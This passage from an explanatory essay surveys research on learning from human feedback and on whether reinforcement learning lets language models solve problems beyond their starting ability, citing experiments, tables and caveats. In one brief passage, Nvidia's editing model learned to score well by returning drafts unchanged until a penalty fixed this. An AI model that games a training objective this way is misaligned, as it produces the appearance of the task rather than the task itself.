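A colour counted as white if its red, green and blue values were all at least 245 out of 255. The results below use the strictest of three measures of progress, which tracks the lowest of the red, green and blue values. Both versions ran in two modes, generational and steady-state. The steady-state mode normally replaces only a few members of the population at a time.

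| | Selection only | Selection and sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Generational: generations needed | 27 | 11 |
| Generational: seconds per generation | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| Generational: total seconds | 147.6 | 103.8 |
| Steady state: generations needed | 19 | 6 |
| Steady state: seconds per generation | 6.5 | 14.2 |
| Steady state: total seconds | 125.7 | 92.3 |

Sliders cut the number of generations by more than half, but each generation took longer, so people saved only 27% to 30% of their time.

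This result supports both sides. A random colour has about a one in 12,600 chance of counting as white, yet people who only selected reached white after seeing about 430 colours. That supports the view that repeated choosing finds what sampling would rarely show. But with sliders they needed only about 180, and since everyone knew exactly what white was, typing in three numbers would have beaten both methods. Selection is more useful when people can recognise what they want but can't specify it.

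The experiment was small, and everyone did the tasks in the same order, with selection first in each pair. Participants had already practised when they used the sliders, which may have exaggerated the sliders' benefit. They may also have been more tired by then, which would have hidden some of it. Cheng and Kosorukoff suggest fatigue as a possible reason generations took longer in the later, steady-state runs, but the experiment wasn't designed to measure it.

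Another way to spare users is to ask for fewer choices. In *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, Quiroz, Louis and colleagues kept a large population but showed users only a small part of it, and asked them to pick just a favourite, or the best and the worst. Software estimated the fitness of the other candidates from their similarity to those picks. On a 100-bit one-max problem, this needed about a tenth as many evaluations as an ordinary interactive algorithm with a small population. But the users were simulated, and similarity is easier to measure between rows of bits than between explanations of a letter.

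### Marking what is wrong

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) describes standard RLHF as "Darwinian" because it selects good traits that already occur in the model's answers. The paper calls its own method "Lamarckian", after the theory that organisms pass on changes they acquire during their lives. People highlight the passages they like and dislike and tick reasons from a list, such as "It's too wordy" or "It misrepresents what the source actually says". The model then rewrites the disliked passages one by one, and each new version becomes the preferred answer in a pair with the previous one.

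The project produced 277 annotated responses to difficult questions about restaurant reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Annotators marked 1,303 passages they disliked, or 4.7 per response. Marking and comparing two responses took 455 seconds on average, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a comparison alone. Annotators evidently spent most of their time reading two long answers carefully, which a comparison also requires.

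CH-Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on different kinds of pairs, and four people judged the results on 40 new prompts. The scores use Elo, the rating system from chess, which is the Bradley-Terry model on another scale.

| Training data | Elo from human judges |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1383 |
| Ordinary comparisons of two sampled answers | 1465 |
| Original answer and a version with the first disliked passage fixed | 1525 |
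| Original answer and the full rewrite | 1612 |
| Successive rewrites, cut to 277 pairs | 1620 |
| Successive rewrites, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 |

The best method led ordinary comparisons by 169 points, which means winning about 73% of the time. But the judges made only 263 comparisons across seven models, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 4 to 247 points, or winning between 51% and 81% of the time. An automatic judge with many more comparisons put the lead at 253 points, with an interval of 207 to 291. The method did almost as well with 277 pairs, so its advantage doesn't come mainly from having more of them. The researchers tested it only on a model with eight billion parameters, so it is unknown whether it would improve a leading model.

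People decided where the answer should change and why, and the machine wrote the new text, so neither C nor H describes the proposer here. With Cheng and Kosorukoff's sliders, users similarly directed a mutation that the program carried out. Unlike the colour program, the language model could use the reason for a change.

Annotators rarely marked exactly the same passages. CH-Wang and colleagues don't regard this as disagreement, because annotators didn't have to mark every fault and might have endorsed one another's marks. But the mismatch means that one person's marks are an incomplete list of an answer's faults.

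### Teaching software to criticise and edit

Nvidia gathered explanations and edits on a much larger scale for *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), with more than 7,000 people from over 80 countries taking part. Three to five annotators each wrote 50 to 250 words on how helpful an answer was, and different annotators then used the three assessments that agreed most to edit the answer. Nvidia left out answers that most annotators found perfect, because they needed no editing, and answers that most found unhelpful, because they would have needed a complete rewrite.

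One model learned to criticise from written assessments of 81,642 answers, and another learned to edit from 14,461 edited answers. Just as a reward model imitates a person choosing between answers, these two imitate a person criticising and a person editing. At first, the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged. Most words in a human edit are the same as in the draft, so the model could score almost perfectly in training by copying the draft. Reinforcement learning with a reward model that penalised unchanged answers fixed this.

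One of the experiments compared editing with choosing, using about the same amount of computing for each. One method sampled 16 answers from a 70-billion-parameter model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The other sampled eight and had each of them criticised and edited before choosing. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, choosing alone raised the score from 85.0 to 88.5, and adding criticism and editing raised it to 91.0. In a small test, human judges preferred the answer from the system with editing on 16 prompts and the original model's on 7, and rated 21 about the same. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 9% of the time.

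The written criticism seems to matter mostly for difficult requests. On Arena-Hard, an editing model trained without it scored 84.5, slightly below the unedited answers, while a comparable model trained with it scored 86.4. The margins of error for these scores are about 1.5 points either way, so the difference between the two models may be partly chance. On AlpacaEval 2, which has easier prompts, the model trained without criticism did better, by 67.4 to 64.4.

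### Comments from ordinary users

People also tell chatbots what is wrong with their answers without being asked. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured the value of these comments by having models revise the same answers with and without them. In a controlled version, software planted one error in each answer, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it erased every account instead of only the inactive ones. A large model fixed 86.3% of these errors unaided and 95.6% with a simulated user's comment. A small model fixed 42.7% unaided and 77.9% with a comment.

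In real conversations, comments raised the large model's rate from 70% to 89% and the small model's from 26% to 53%. These numbers are less reliable because the test was whether the new answer addressed the user's comment, which favours a model that has read it, and because the automatic judge agreed only weakly with a human annotator. Only about half the comments concerned faults that would matter to everyone. The rest included personal requests, such as for a vegan version of a recipe, which shouldn't change the answer other users get.

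Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked at the real conversations in which only the revision made with the comment had fixed the problem. An AI judge, which could also call a tie, preferred the fixed revision in 34% of these cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. A developer who replaced written comments with such a judge's choices would often lose the correction.

A comment improves one answer, but later users benefit only if the model learns to give the better answer without it. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, found that ordinary reinforcement learning on both a first answer and its revision after a critique improved the revision but did little for the first answer. In their main method, the model also answers, reads a critique and revises, but training then makes the revised answer more probable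 in response to the original prompt alone. They regard text feedback as falling between demonstrations, which are costly, and preference labels or right-or-wrong rewards, which give "a single bit of information per rollout" (one sampled attempt).

The method scores each revision against the average reward of the *first* attempts. If all eight first attempts fail, they give GRPO no training signal, but their average reward is 0, so a correct revision has an advantage of 1. Comparing revisions only with one another would work badly whenever critiques were effective. If 95% of revisions succeeded, all eight would be correct about 66% of the time, and every advantage would then be 0. The method outperformed GRPO on logic puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing.

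### What one edit teaches

When someone corrects a model's draft of an email, the edit supplies three training signals. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that the final text is a demonstration, the pair of draft and final text is a preference, and the amount of editing is a penalty. They prove that learning from each signal fails under different conditions.

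Imitating the final text works well if people edit thoroughly. Let γ be the smallest probability that a user turns a draft into the ideal answer in one go. Misra and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, edited answers are closer to the ideal than the drafts by at least a factor of 1 − γ:

$$\text{distance}(\text{edits}, \text{ideal}) \le (1-\gamma)\,\text{distance}(\text{drafts}, \text{ideal})$$

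Distance here means total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the drafts start at a distance of 0.8, users with γ = 0.9 bring the edited answers to 0.08 or less. With γ = 0.1, the edited answers are only guaranteed to be within 0.72, and a model that imitates them perfectly could remain that far away however many edits it is trained on. If users also edit the improved model's drafts, repeated rounds could still close the gap, much as they do with choosing.

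Treating the edit as a preference avoids this problem, because the final text only has to be better than the draft. But the proof requires that the chance of a person changing answer A into B, divided by the chance of changing B into A, equal the ratio of the two answers' probabilities under the ideal model. The data must also cover the relevant answers well enough. Learning from the amount of editing reduces everything the person wrote to one number, and the guarantee then depends on how well the starting model covers good answers, as with an ordinary reward.

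The experiments used AI models as simulated users, each with a hidden list of preferences about summaries or emails. "Strong" users edited answers to meet every preference on their list, while "weak" users edited them to meet only some each time. The table shows how much editing the trained model's answers still needed from a strong user, relative to their length, so lower is better.

| Training method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
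|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the final text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on draft and final text | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and DPO together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switch between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation gained almost nothing from weak users' summaries. Using the same edits as both demonstrations and preferences worked far better on summaries than either use alone, but hardly helped with emails from weak users. The method in the last row tries all the trained models on new requests and increasingly uses whichever people edit least. It was never the best, but it avoided the worst failures. Misra and colleagues didn't test the third signal, the amount of editing, as a training reward.

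### People may judge better than they write

The most obvious objection to asking people for more than a choice is the effort it takes. CH-Wang and colleagues borrow the phrase "intelligent design" for having people edit answers directly, which they say often takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to do at scale. Marking passages avoids most of that effort. Users of writing and coding assistants also edit drafts for their own purposes, at no cost to the developer, although their edits may reflect personal taste.

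Paid editors have different incentives. Early in HelpSteer3, many ignored the written feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. These bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while good edits lengthened them by about 33. Wang and colleagues suspect that editors found it easier to delete text than to write it.

A deeper objection is that a person may recognise a good answer without being able to write one. Many of the researchers who built Llama 2 in 2023 initially preferred human-written examples, because each one contains much more information than a choice between answers. They changed their minds during the project because annotators' writing varied widely, and a model that imitated it also learned from the worst examples. Such a model could write only as well as the most skilled annotators. People were more consistent when they compared answers, and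 they could judge writing better than their own. The OpenAI experiment in which people preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones fits this account.

Models have improved greatly since 2023, so fewer annotators can now write a better complete answer than the model's. This limits what a model can learn by imitating them, but an edit used as a preference only has to improve on the model's draft, and an explanation doesn't have to be well written. A tenant who could never draft a legal explanation can still report that the landlord's letter gives a different date from the model's summary. People also often disagree when choosing between answers. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons.

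A model may still learn poorly from text very unlike its own. Suppose a revised answer has 100 tokens, each 10% less probable without the critique than with it. The whole answer is then about 38,000 times less probable. An exact correction for this difference would give the revision a weight of about one in 38,000, so it would barely affect training, while a few revisions with large weights could dominate. Song and colleagues got better results by leaving the correction out, which biases the calculation but makes training more stable. Misra and colleagues found that models trained with DPO on edits, alone or combined with imitation, tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to trim the output of every method before scoring it.

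For this reason, CH-Wang and colleagues had the model rewrite its own answers. They hoped that if the model could already produce a text when given the right comments, it would more easily learn to produce it without them. Training with standard DPO on the small successive edits still sometimes broke down completely, so they used a variant designed for pairs of very similar answers. This approach also works only if the model can carry out the instruction. If it is told that the notice is invalid because the landlord gave too little warning, it can probably write a good explanation. But if a poet dislikes the rhythm of a line and the model's rewrites are no better, the poet has to write the line.

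## Does training reach solutions the starting model never produces?

The first two views make different, testable predictions. If training only reweights what a model already produces, the starting model should solve any problem that the trained model solves, given enough attempts. If repeated choosing adds up to more than reweighting, the trained model should solve some problems that the starting model never solves, however many attempts it gets.

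Nearly all the experiments on this question use verifiable rewards, so software rather than a person checks the answers. In Kosorukoff's terms they are CC, with a selector almost as exact as the fitness function in the one-max problem. They are good tests of the proposer because a failure is unlikely to come from poor judgement. But they apply only partly to human feedback, because a checker marks answers right or wrong, while a person can prefer the better of two wrong answers or choose the worse one by mistake.

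### Pass@k and its weaknesses

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 0.1% chance of solving it in one attempt, 23% in 256 and 64% in 1,024. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k at a large *k* measures how many problems it can solve at all. Reweighting should raise pass@1 much more than pass@k at a large *k*.

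Researchers usually draw more samples than they need, *n* in all, and count the number that are correct, *c*. They then calculate how often a random selection of *k* samples would include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If two samples out of 512 are correct, for example, pass@256 for that problem is about 75%.

In these experiments, "never" means "not in *k* attempts", because no finite number of failures can rule out a small probability of success. At 95% confidence, 64 failures in a row show only that the success rate is below about one in 22, and 1,024 show only that it is below about one in 340.

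Lucky guesses also count as successes. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer to a given problem about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that their models rarely solved. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model had solved 25 such problems, 24 of them with sound reasoning at least once. On AIME 2024, it had reasoned soundly at least once on five of the six problems that the researchers could judge clearly. They also found the same overall pattern in programming, where a wrong program has almost no chance of passing every test.

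### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence that training stays within what the starting model can already produce comes from Yue and colleagues. With one attempt per problem, the models they tested did better after reinforcement learning. With more attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook the trained ones. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, first-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

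The base model could also solve nearly every AIME 2024 problem that the trained model solved. The researchers then measured how probable the trained model's solutions were under the base model, and found that they resembled the base model's own more typical solutions. They checked this on only two problems.

Reduced variety explains only part of the loss at large *k*. The trained model still fell behind when Yue and colleagues raised its sampling temperature until its answers were as random as the base model's. Adding a small KL penalty, which is meant to preserve the starting model's variety, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. Increasing the number of answers per training prompt from 8 to 32 helped slightly.

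Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that a small base model got wrong, judged by its single most likely answer, and its trained version got right. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29. This supports the idea of a boundary only weakly, because the base model's random samples were correct 23.5% of the time, and it solved 60% of the problems with four attempts.

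Some of the improvement from reinforcement learning is in how a model formats its answers, not in its reasoning. In the main experiment by Du and colleagues, an answer earned a reward only if it was correct and appeared inside a special marker. A short period of training raised the share of answers that met both conditions from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the share that were correct, with or without the marker, rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. The researchers then took the untrained model and strengthened the internal features that training had amplified, most of which related to layout, such as line breaks and the edges of formulas. This raised the share of answers meeting both conditions to 19.2%, about as high as training had. Training for another 2,000 steps did improve the model's mathematics, raising accuracy without regard to format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

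### Problems chosen because base models fail

Pass@k can't reveal much new ability on a benchmark that the base model almost completes. Many open base models solve nearly all of AIME 2024 and MATH-500 within 1,024 attempts. For *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) therefore collected problems that such models fail to solve. Starting with 53,682 candidates, they removed ambiguous problems and those that a seven-billion-parameter model solved within 16 attempts. They kept only problems for which one of two stronger models reproduced the official answer, which showed that the problems were solvable. The final set has 181 problems, each of which at least one open model failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. They are ordinary school-competition problems, and GPT-5's median rating of their difficulty for people was only 4 out of 10.

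The researchers also found seven ways in which standard checkers reject correct answers. For example, some read only the first of several boxed answers, and others require the word "Answer" to come first. An automatic selector can therefore be wrong, which is one reason the set includes only problems whose answer is a single whole number.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues call the share of previously unsolved problems that a trained model solves within 1,024 attempts its expansion rate.

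| Trained model | Method | Problems its base model failed | Expansion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 5.2% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 7.8% |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 2 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9.6% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66.4% |

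In distillation, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions written by a stronger model, its teacher. The teacher is an outside proposer because it supplies solutions that the learner didn't write. A person who writes a worked solution is also an outside proposer. The equivalent in a genetic algorithm would be bringing in fitter individuals from another population. Yue and colleagues also found that a distilled model outperformed its base model at every number of attempts they tried, unlike models trained with reinforcement learning.

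The size of the gap in the table is uncertain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues warn that the two groups aren't directly comparable because they have different base models and training. Selecting problems by failure also exaggerates the gains. A base model with a one-in-1,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 36% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, and a 64% chance of solving it at least once in another 1,024. Some base models would therefore probably "expand" on a second run without any training. This effect matters most for the lowest rates, which come from only 6 to 11 problems.

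Skywork's higher rate suggests that the limit depends partly on the training method. Its developers sampled at a higher temperature and took steps to keep the model's answers varied, which probably helped it find solutions that the other models missed.

### Changing one token in 25

A whole solution can fail because of a few bad decisions. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how many decisions reinforcement learning needs to change. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base and a trained version of it together on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote the solution, but software inserted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. First-attempt success rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, compared with 19.3% for the trained model alone, so these few tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain.

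The first inserted token was always "Alright", the trained model's usual opening. Making the base model start with that word and write the rest without help recovered 35% of the gain. Most of the later insertions were ordinary changes of wording. The trained model also often wrote "Wait", usually before checking a step. But a fixed rule that inserted "Wait" at likely places cut the base model's success to 4.5%, so the benefit apparently depends on which changes are made and where.

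Zhang and colleagues also tested sharpening, which makes a model's most likely answers even more likely. Their method samples whole answers in proportion to the fourth power of their original probability, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. On AIME, sharpening gave no consistent improvement over the base model. On the easier MATH-500, it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning in three pairs of models.

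The experiment shows that reinforcement learning does more than make likely answers more likely, but this doesn't refute the reweighting view. Sharpening favours answers that were already likely, right or wrong, whereas the exponential formula for the best balance between reward and penalty favours answers with high rewards, including rare ones. Reinforcement learning could still be raising the probability of correct answers that the base model seldom gave. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%.

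The system that combined the two models solved 67.5% with the same number of attempts. This suggests that a trained model's decisions can be more useful than its own pass@k indicates, since the hybrid kept more of the base model's variety. Zhang and colleagues don't take the result as proof of reasoning unavailable to the base model, because the system is a hybrid and the number of attempts is finite.

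Whether a solution counts as new also depends on whether we compare its exact text or its method. The combined system's solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, and software inserted roughly 250 of them. If the base model had given each inserted token a 20% chance, it would have chosen all 250 about once in 10¹⁷⁵ attempts. The base model would then almost never produce the same text, but it may often use the same method, because a vast number of other wordings would reach the same answer.

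### Searching in several steps

Some tasks require a model to act, read the result and act again. For example, a model with a search tool has to look up who directed a film before it can look up the director's nationality. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measures pass@(k,T), the share of problems that a model solves in *k* attempts with at most *T* rounds of search in each. More attempts can't make up for too few rounds, because a model limited to one search per attempt can't use the result to make a second search.

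They tested a seven-billion-parameter model on 100 such two-step questions, allowing 64 attempts and five rounds. The base model solved 77 and the version trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. With one attempt, the base model was slightly ahead, 36.3% to 33.5%, but the trained model took the lead as the number of attempts grew, which is the opposite of the trend Yue and colleagues found.

The effect is small, however. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model didn't, and lost one. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems that the training hadn't prepared it for, the model gained three and lost three.

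The experiment gives stronger evidence about demonstrations. Zhai and colleagues trained a third model to imitate expert searches on the same 200 training questions, and it solved only 73 of the two-step test questions. The reinforcement learning model solved nine questions that the imitator could not, while the imitator solved one that the reinforcement learning model could not. Chance would produce a split this uneven about 2% of the time. In 64 attempts at a question, the imitator tried an average of about 15 different series of searches, the base model 40, and the reinforcement learning model 46. Training on outside proposals can therefore narrow what a model tries, especially when the examples are few and alike.

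Zhai and colleagues call their main result an expansion of the agent's capability, but they explain it as reweighting. They say training favours those of the base model's existing search strategies that more often lead to a correct answer. Both descriptions can be accurate, because reweighting can raise a success rate from far below one in 64 to well above it.

### A curriculum with a little outside help

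Standard GRPO gets no reward signal from a problem when every attempt at it fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to make such problems useful for training. In each of three rounds, they gave the learner model 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by how soon it first succeeded. A teacher model then wrote solutions to about 20 problems, half of which the learner had solved only after more than 32 attempts and half of which it hadn't solved at all. They trained the learner briefly on these solutions, then used reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

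Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points, while plain reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Counting each pairing of a model and a problem as one case, the base models failed all 256 attempts in 538 cases. After the curriculum, 226 of these became solvable. The number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so about 38 cases that had been solvable no longer were.

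This is partly an outside proposal, because a teacher supplied solutions. Those solutions covered only about 60 problems over the three rounds, and the tests used other problems, so the models must have generalised from what they learned. But the main comparison with plain reinforcement learning changes both the teaching and the choice of problems, so it can't show how much the curriculum would have achieved without a teacher.

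The average for plain reinforcement learning also combines large gains and large losses. On AIME 2025, it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. On MATH-500, it lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@256 from 73.6% to 55.4%. These results from Cai and colleagues are evidence against the claims that reinforcement learning without outside help always narrows what a model can solve or always leaves it unchanged.

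### Learning to combine skills

A new solution can consist entirely of old skills combined in a new way. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning can produce such a solution. According to Qu's summary in *Primitives and Paths* (2026), they taught models separate functions such as *f* and *g* but withheld the combination *f*(*g*(*x*)), in which the output of *g* is the input of *f*. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and they could apply what they had learned in new settings.

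Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got the opposite result with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Their problems used arithmetic on eleven numbers whose names they had scrambled, so that the model couldn't rely on ordinary arithmetic from pretraining. Some problems chained several short calculations, each using the previous result. When the model had first seen worked examples with two chained calculations, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five. Reinforcement learning brought no improvement on chains when the model had seen only the separate calculations.

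The same researchers taught models to work forwards from the start of a problem, backwards from its result, or both. Reinforcement learning never taught a model a method it lacked. A model that knew only how to work forwards stayed at about 11% accuracy on problems that suit working backwards. A model that had seen both methods chose between them at random at first, but it learned to match the method to the problem, and its accuracy rose from 47.0% to 95.7%.

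Reinforcement learning could also greatly improve a method a model already had. On problems suited to its method, the backward-only model's score rose from 38.9% to 96.0% when training used problems with more steps than the worked examples. Training on problems no longer than the examples lowered the score on longer ones to 25.6%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues connect this with *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL ...* (2025), in which Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that reinforcement learning carries over to harder problems when its training problems are slightly harder than those in pretraining. The gains come on problems at the edge of a model's competence, where it fails often but not always.

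Other experiments mostly support the idea that practice on combinations matters. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately often reached over 69% accuracy on each, but usually failed problems that needed both. On problems that called for a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on problems with two linked parts and tested them on problems with three. A four-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69.4% on the three-part problems, compared with 40.3% after reinforcement learning on ordinary problems. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks also improves the separate skills, while practice on separate skills may not be enough for combined tasks.

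Reinforcement learning can also teach models to combine skills in new ways. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) studied Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines a list of numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. Their models learned to handle longer lists and to build solutions with structures they hadn't seen in training. Some structures were harder for them than others of the same depth.

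### Both skills but no sampled combination

Qu's own experiment offers a way to reconcile these results. It uses two operations on strings of five digits. *F* moves the first digit to the end, and *G* adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying *F* to 40721 gives 07214, and applying *G* to that gives 37214. Each test problem requires a series of two to four operations that includes both *F* and *G*.

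Qu taught three small models both operations until they performed each almost perfectly on its own. Some versions also saw 100 or 300 worked examples combining the two. Before reinforcement learning, every version made 64 attempts at each of 150 new problems. All versions then received the same GRPO training, which rewarded an attempt only if every step was correct. The results after training are averages of three runs.

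| Model | Worked combinations | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@64 before | Pass@64 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 6.4% | 45.2% | 18.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 300 | 75.1% | 98.8% | 89.3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100 | 4.6% | 31.1% | 7.3% | 32.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 300 | 19.2% | 86.8% | 53.3% | 97.1% |
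| Gemma-3-1B | 0 | 0% | 47.6% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 100 | 54.8% | 97.9% | 63.3% | 99.1% |

The two Qwen models had both skills, but without worked examples of combining them, they learned nothing from reinforcement learning. After 100 such examples, they sometimes produced a complete solution, and reinforcement learning then made them more reliable and increased the number of problems they could solve in 64 attempts.

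Gemma seems to be an exception, since it had also failed every attempt at the test problems. But Qu found in its training records that it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning began. If it solved each of the six once, that is about one success in 21,000 attempts. Training built on these rare successes and brought it to nearly 48% on problems it had never solved before.

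Gemma's result gives some support to both views. As the reweighting view predicts, a complete solution has to appear at least once before this kind of reward can reinforce it. But training did more than make six solutions more common. It also enabled the model to use the combination to solve many problems that it hadn't solved in any test. After training, pass@64 was only 2.4 points above pass@1, so the model solved some problems nearly every time and the others hardly ever.

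The same mechanism could explain why Yuan's and Krishnamurthy's teams disagree. Perhaps the models in Yuan's experiment occasionally produced a combination by chance and those in Krishnamurthy's didn't. Qu didn't repeat either experiment, so this is a guess.

Qu began with the idea that two measurements would predict the effect of training, one of the separate skills and one of complete solutions. The results support the second much more clearly. Models that had practised only *F* and then seen 300 worked combinations still scored almost zero on *G* alone. Yet they used *G* correctly in some complete solutions, and reinforcement learning raised their first-attempt success from less than 1% to between 17% and 40%. Qu concludes that the experiments don't yet show that measuring separate skills improves the prediction. The experiments also involve only small models and an artificial task.

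Human feedback might have helped the two Qwen models that stayed at zero, because a person could have preferred a failed attempt that applied *F* correctly to one that got every step wrong, while Qu's checker scored both as failures. Nobody tested this here, and human feedback would help only if the model's failures differed in useful ways.

### New mathematics from frontier systems

Far more capable systems have recently found solutions that no person had found. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, Retraction Watch, October 2026). In December Anthropic's model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, in a paper that constructs a counterexample. *Has an artificial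 intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) describes the proof.

These results show that language models can go beyond what people have written, but not which part of the training made that possible. A proof can be new to mathematics even if the model could have produced it, very rarely, before reinforcement learning. To check, researchers would have to give the model from before that stage the same problems, tools and number of attempts. Frontier models also learn from large collections of text and from worked solutions by people and other models, so the effect of the reward is hard to separate from the effect of these outside proposals.

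For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but already knew of the method, so an outside proposal may have helped them. The test has the same limitation as the mathematical successes, because it measures finished systems. The first two models may have failed because training couldn't take them beyond their starting point, or because they ran the wrong experiments, misread the results or needed more attempts.

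## Do the answers on offer contain what people want?

Software can check the answer to a mathematics problem, but not whether a reply is the best way to comfort someone who is grieving. On questions of values and taste, developers learn what people want by seeing which of the candidate answers they choose, so the data doesn't record a wish that none of the candidates meets.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one about taking time to heal. If all four candidate replies are secular, a religious person can still pick the warmest or the shortest, but that choice doesn't show whether they would have preferred a religious reply. Hiring more annotators doesn't help if they all see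 only secular replies.

### What 15,000 people chose and what 21 models wrote

The researchers first measured how much people's preferences vary. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose among four answers. One was a Llama model's usual answer. The researchers prepared the other three, two expressing opposite values and one balanced.

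For 70% of the prompts, the opposite values came from two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion and established beliefs, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put individual autonomy first.

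A choice scored 0 if it was traditional or survival, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expression. In every country, people's average scores centred on "balanced", but many people leaned clearly towards each combination of values. Most of the disagreement was within countries rather than between them.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues then had 21 models answer the same prompts, and a judge based on GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one. In English, all 21 models scored almost entirely on the secular-rational and self-expression side, where only 41% of people's scores fell. This tendency was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

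The 41% figure counts people who scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions, so the other 59% don't necessarily dislike the models' answers. The researchers left out every choice of the ordinary Llama answer, so some satisfaction with it doesn't show. Each person also saw few prompts, about seven per dimension if the prompts were split equally, so someone who chose at random could easily score 0.35 or 0.65. Part of the spread between people may therefore be chance.

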